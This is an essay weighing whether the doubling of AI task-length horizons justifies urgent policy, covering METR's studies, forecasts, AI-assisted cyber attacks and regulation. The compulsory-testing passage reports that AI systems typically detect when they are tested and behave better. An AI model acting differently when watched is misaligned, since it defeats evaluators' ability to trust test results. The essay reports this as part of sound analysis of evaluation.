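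Even when a model passes a test without cheating, its work may not be good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models. Of these changes, 265 had passed SWE-bench's automatic test. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the models' results for the reviewers' inconsistency. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the test. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other parts of the code or did not fix the problem.

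The result shows that a company relying on the automatic test alone would overestimate how much work it could hand over to AI without review. The half of AI's code that fell short is not necessarily useless, though. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after criticism, and METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults.

METR also estimated that the share of changes maintainers would accept rose more slowly than the share that passed the test, by 9.6 percentage points a year. A trend based on automatic scoring may therefore exaggerate progress towards usable work. But the estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, and if only models that were the best available at release are included, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls the evidence weak. The newest model in the study was Claude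 Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results may differ for models of late 2026.

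## Whether the trend supports the policies drawn from it

Ministers, economists and witnesses before Congress have used the doubling of AI task length to argue that governments must hurry. Few of them set out every step. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The length of tasks AI can complete in tests has doubled steadily.
2. It will go on doubling.
3. Test results carry over to real work and real attacks.
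4. The effects will follow soon.
5. Governments act more slowly than that.
6. So governments should act now.

METR and AISI have good evidence that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled in their tests. Any broader conclusion depends on evidence from outside the tests, and would still leave open what governments should do.

### Past growth and Marcus's objections

AI task length has grown exponentially, but the rate has changed. Describing the growth as a steady seven-month doubling understates recent progress, so correcting the error strengthens the case for urgency.

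Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, raised more basic objections in 2025. He argued that the time a task takes people is an arbitrary measure of its difficulty for a machine, that a 50% success rate is a low standard, and that a trend in software tasks does not justify predictions about AI in general.

Marcus was partly right about the measure. AISI accepts that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly and easily completes others they find hard. But over the full range of METR's tasks, the time a task takes people tracks its difficulty for AI well enough to show a trend. The 50% success rate matters for what AI can be trusted with, but in METR's original data, the length of tasks AI could complete grew about as fast at 80% as at 50%. Marcus's point about scope has held up best, because METR still has no growth rate for work that depends on judgment.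 On software tasks, AI has so far improved faster than the extrapolation he distrusted predicted.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown or a speed-up

Limits on computing power are one reason growth in task length might slow. In the talk *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, METR researcher Becker (2025) assumed that AI capabilities grow in proportion to the growth in computing power. On that assumption, if computing power grows half as fast, task length takes twice as long to double. Becker thought physical limits such as electricity might be manageable until 2030, but money could run short sooner because even the largest companies and states cannot increase their spending indefinitely.

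A slowdown matters more for distant milestones than for near ones. Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every four months. It would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in October 2028. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months at the start of 2028, the date would move to the middle of 2029. But Becker's example was a month-long task, and AI would reach that length in the summer of 2027, before the slowdown began.

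Growth could also slow because reinforcement learning stops producing such large gains. AI companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where this training works best. It found no similar acceleration on a test that companies had not focused on, although it had too little early data on that test to be sure.

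If reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost, the doubling time could rise back towards seven months. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no such rise, but it is an average over years, so it could hide a slowdown in the last few months.

The main argument for acceleration is that AI now helps build AI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many other bottlenecks. Newsroom America mentions a November METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

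Cotra gives a different reason why growth might accelerate sharply. Teams routinely divide months-long projects among several people, which they can't usefully do with a one-hour debugging job. If most long projects consist of tasks lasting a few weeks, then an AI that reliably handles 80 hours of work could make progress on a project of any size by handing pieces to other AI agents. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

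None of these arguments shows when the pace might change. Officials can reasonably plan on the recent rate continuing for another year or two, but they should say that this is a bet.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a 24-hour horizon, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

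The best available figure for November is about 40 hours, from Faisal's account of METR's update. It is second-hand and has no stated success rate, so the scores in the table are approximate.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast case described by ryan_greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | Just over 2 hours in August 2025, so too fast |
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | One working month by late 2029 | Likely to arrive early |
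| Hammond, September 2025 | 8 hours within 8 to 14 months | About 12 hours after 5 months, so probably too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours, so too slow |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours, so too fast so far |
| METR's trend for models since 2023, extended | About 45 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours, so close |

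The plain extrapolation did better than either of Cotra's judgments, although one good year is weak evidence for a method. The misses also look smaller in months than in hours. At a four-month doubling time, going from 24 hours to 40 takes about three months, and going from 40 to 100 takes about five.

The original forecast by Kwa and colleagues now looks too cautious. Going from 40 hours to a working month takes two doublings. Even if each doubling took seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2028, before the paper's 80% interval begins.

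Some forecasts are hard to check because the unit is ambiguous. In an explainer for policymakers, Fox expected AI to reach tasks lasting a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031 if the trend continued. Those dates fit a doubling every seven months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours only if a week means 168 hours, including nights and weekends. With a 40-hour week, the same calculation gives early 2027. A minister who repeated "week-long tasks in 2028" would probably mean a working week, and would be giving a date about a year later than the trend implies.

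### From tests to real work

METR's 2025 trial was for a while the best-known evidence that test results do not carry over to real work. Experienced developers brought tasks from open-source projects they maintained, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI.

In the talk, Becker gave several explanations for the slowdown. The developers already knew their projects well, and some probably knew how to make a change before they began. They also had to check that the AI's code solved the problem, followed the project's conventions and didn't break anything else, and then clean it up. Some may have still been learning to use the tools, which can take time before it saves any. Becker found this plausible, but doubted that it accounted for the whole difference.

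That result is now out of date. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, that newer models appeared to speed developers up materially, but it could not say by how much. Some developers had refused to take part or had withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understated the gain. Others were running several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

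METR therefore tried another design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026. It asked every participant to make the same training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows that a better model can make a skilled person faster on a realistic task, at least when the result is easy to measure. Because everyone used AI, it cannot show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

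AI companies report large gains in their own work, but also large gaps. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

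The two announcements are compatible, since a system that can do some tasks lasting days may still fail at half of those lasting hours. But someone who read only the September announcement would probably expect a much more dependable system.

At an 80% success rate, the gap is wider still. Naam extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September and calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible at every length, and success on the rest fell with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon would be only a quarter of what it would be without the impossible tasks. The 50% horizon would fall by less than a third. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, but a factor of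 133 would need other causes too.

So test results do carry over to real work, at a heavy discount. Nobody has enough data to show whether the discount is shrinking.

### From tests to real attacks

Cyber attacks are a better test of the official argument, because the UK government issued a warning in April and its own agency has since reported on what happened.

The expected rise in attacks did not come for several months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that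 officials had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of weaknesses vendors were finding.

Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers had connected software for testing an organization's defenses to cheap open models, or to illegally resold access to commercial ones. The combination searched exhaustively, learned from its failures and cost little to run at scale. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission.

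The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited, and judged that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future ones might be stealthier.

This supports the warning that Kendall and Jarvis gave businesses more than it supports their reason for it. They cited the doubling of frontier capabilities, and AISI's doubling time measures how hard a task the best models can complete. The NCSC instead described attackers doing familiar things faster, more cheaply and more often. Falling prices and the spread of capable open models could have caused that change even if the best models had stopped improving in April. Frontier progress still matters, because cheap models will later do roughly what today's expensive ones can.

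The NCSC had correctly predicted the direction and mechanism of the rise in attacks without using a doubling time. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, it wrote that AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known weaknesses and increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Martin's report gives no count of attacks, so nobody can compare the size of the rise with AISI's trend.

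Faster progress does change the advice on how quickly to install fixes. After two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyber range on 1 December, the NCSC wanted IT teams to install fixes within hours and reduce what they expose to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A company that patches monthly can therefore be too slow even if it follows all the usual rules.

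### How soon the effects follow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades, however quickly test scores rise. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process of adoption by people and organizations. A hospital or bank that adopts AI has to reorganize its work, train its staff, satisfy its regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories likewise took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it.

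Becker's argument about bottlenecks gives a way to put numbers on part of this. If AI speeds up a share s of a job by a factor of k and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half of a job 10 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the job would go only twice as fast. A company could therefore buy a far better model and notice little difference in how quickly the job gets done.

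The formula also supports a counterargument, because longer time horizons let AI take on more of the job, which raises s. If AI does 90% of the job 10 times faster, the whole job gets done 5.3 times faster. Progress could therefore make little difference for years and then have large effects within a short time, once few bottlenecks remain.

Adoption also varies greatly between users. Becker distinguishes legal restrictions, which can last a long time, from resistance inside a firm, which may give way when a new competitor organizes its work differently. AI companies have already adopted their own tools, and OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval and can tolerate many failures. The marked rise in attacks began about five months after AISI tested Mythos, later than some officials feared but much sooner than decades.

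Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore more persuasive about hospitals and banks than about hackers. Officials who use the same doubling time to predict both attacks and job losses overlook this difference. In more recent comments reported by Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's move to more creative tests in November, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

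### How many doublings fit into two years

Suppose a government proposes a law today that takes effect in two years. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours and applies AISI's first estimate, the ministers' figure and METR's latest estimate. Applying all three to software tasks makes them comparable, but the result is only an illustration.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | 40 hours becomes | Time until month-long tasks |
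|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3 | 8 times | 320 hours, or 8 working weeks | 16 months |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times | 2,560 hours, or 15 working months | 8 months |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | 102 times | 4,060 hours, or 2 working years | 7 months |

Legislators can ignore the difference between doubling times of 4 and 3.6 months, which adds less than one doubling over two years. The difference between eight months and four matters much more. One of Naam's estimates for OpenAI is that horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on tests. If that is right and both grow at the same rate, then in two years real-work horizons would be about a quarter as long as today's test horizons if they doubled every eight months, and about twice as long if they doubled every four.

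At any of these rates, a law that applied only to models able to do month-long tasks would be out of date before it took effect. Lawmakers can avoid this by letting a regulator revise the threshold, or by writing duties that do not depend on one.

Two years is a realistic length for the example, since Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for the most powerful models had not become law two years later. Governments can do other things much faster. Kendall and Jarvis wrote to businesses about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the NCSC published its advice on the same day as AISI's December result. The International AI Safety Report began publishing updates between its yearly editions because its scientists considered a yearly edition too slow. The claim that governments act too slowly is fair for legislation, but not for advice or testing.

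A short doubling time is also an argument for waiting a little before making a drastic decision. If task length doubles every four months, officials learn a lot in four months. Waiting makes sense only if they use the time to gather evidence and can still act afterward.

### What each policy needs besides the trend

People have used the same trend to argue for ordinary cyber security, testing rules and faster development. Campaigners for a moratorium rely on a similar belief in rapid progress. The case for each policy also needs at least one premise that no doubling time can establish.

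| Policy | Further premise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cyber security | Basic measures stop most AI-assisted attacks and cost less than the damage they prevent |
| Compulsory testing | Tests reveal dangerous abilities in time, companies would not test enough voluntarily, and somebody can act on a bad result |
| Moratorium on superintelligence | Further development risks a catastrophe that safeguards cannot prevent, and enough countries would comply |
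| Faster development | The benefits outweigh the risks, regulation is what holds them back, and falling behind rivals would be worse |

The case for ordinary cyber security depends on the premise that good practice prevents attacks, as well as on the trend. That premise has better evidence than the ones the other policies need, since the NCSC found that good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

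The case for compulsory testing is harder. Rapid progress quickly makes old results outdated, which is a good reason to test often. But it also saturates the tests, and METR's progress report adds that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. Becker also points out that an evaluator can argue today that a model is safe partly because it cannot do sufficiently demanding work, but that a model's remaining failures would offer little reassurance if it succeeded at very hard, long tasks 90% of the time. The evaluator would then need evidence about the model's behavior or the controls around it, and a testing law written around what models can do would have to cover behavior and controls too.

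AI companies have taken some precautions without proof of danger. According to Transformer, several released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological or other weapons. Governments could adopt the same standard in a testing law, but they would have to decide how much doubt justifies precautions, and they could not determine that from the doubling time of AI task length.

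A fast trend leaves less time to prevent harm, which supports a moratorium, but it also leaves less time to negotiate one. Supporters need to show that AI's ability to complete longer software tasks leads to systems people cannot control, which METR's chart does not measure. They also have to answer the peers who doubted that other countries would comply. Opponents who want faster development also need evidence beyond the trend. The White House economists could show that AI was improving quickly under existing rules, but this is weak evidence that those rules were holding it back.

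Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend what they call resilience. They want governments to prefer measures that limit harm under many possible futures, such as stronger defenses and better information about how people use AI. They are wary of restricting who can build powerful models, because this concentrates control in a few companies and fails badly if the restriction breaks down. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years will find resilience inadequate, because ordinary preparation, however thorough, may not be enough for a system that outperforms people at everything.

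The consequences of being wrong also differ between policies. A measure that imposes a burden of size C and would prevent a harm of size H is worth taking when the chance that it is needed exceeds C/H. Installing security updates takes so little effort that even a small chance of attack justifies it. A moratorium could delay new medicines and give an advantage to any country that ignored it, so its supporters must argue either that catastrophe is fairly likely or that it would be so harmful that a small chance is enough. Those who would remove safeguards to speed up development must argue that the chance of serious harm is low enough to accept.
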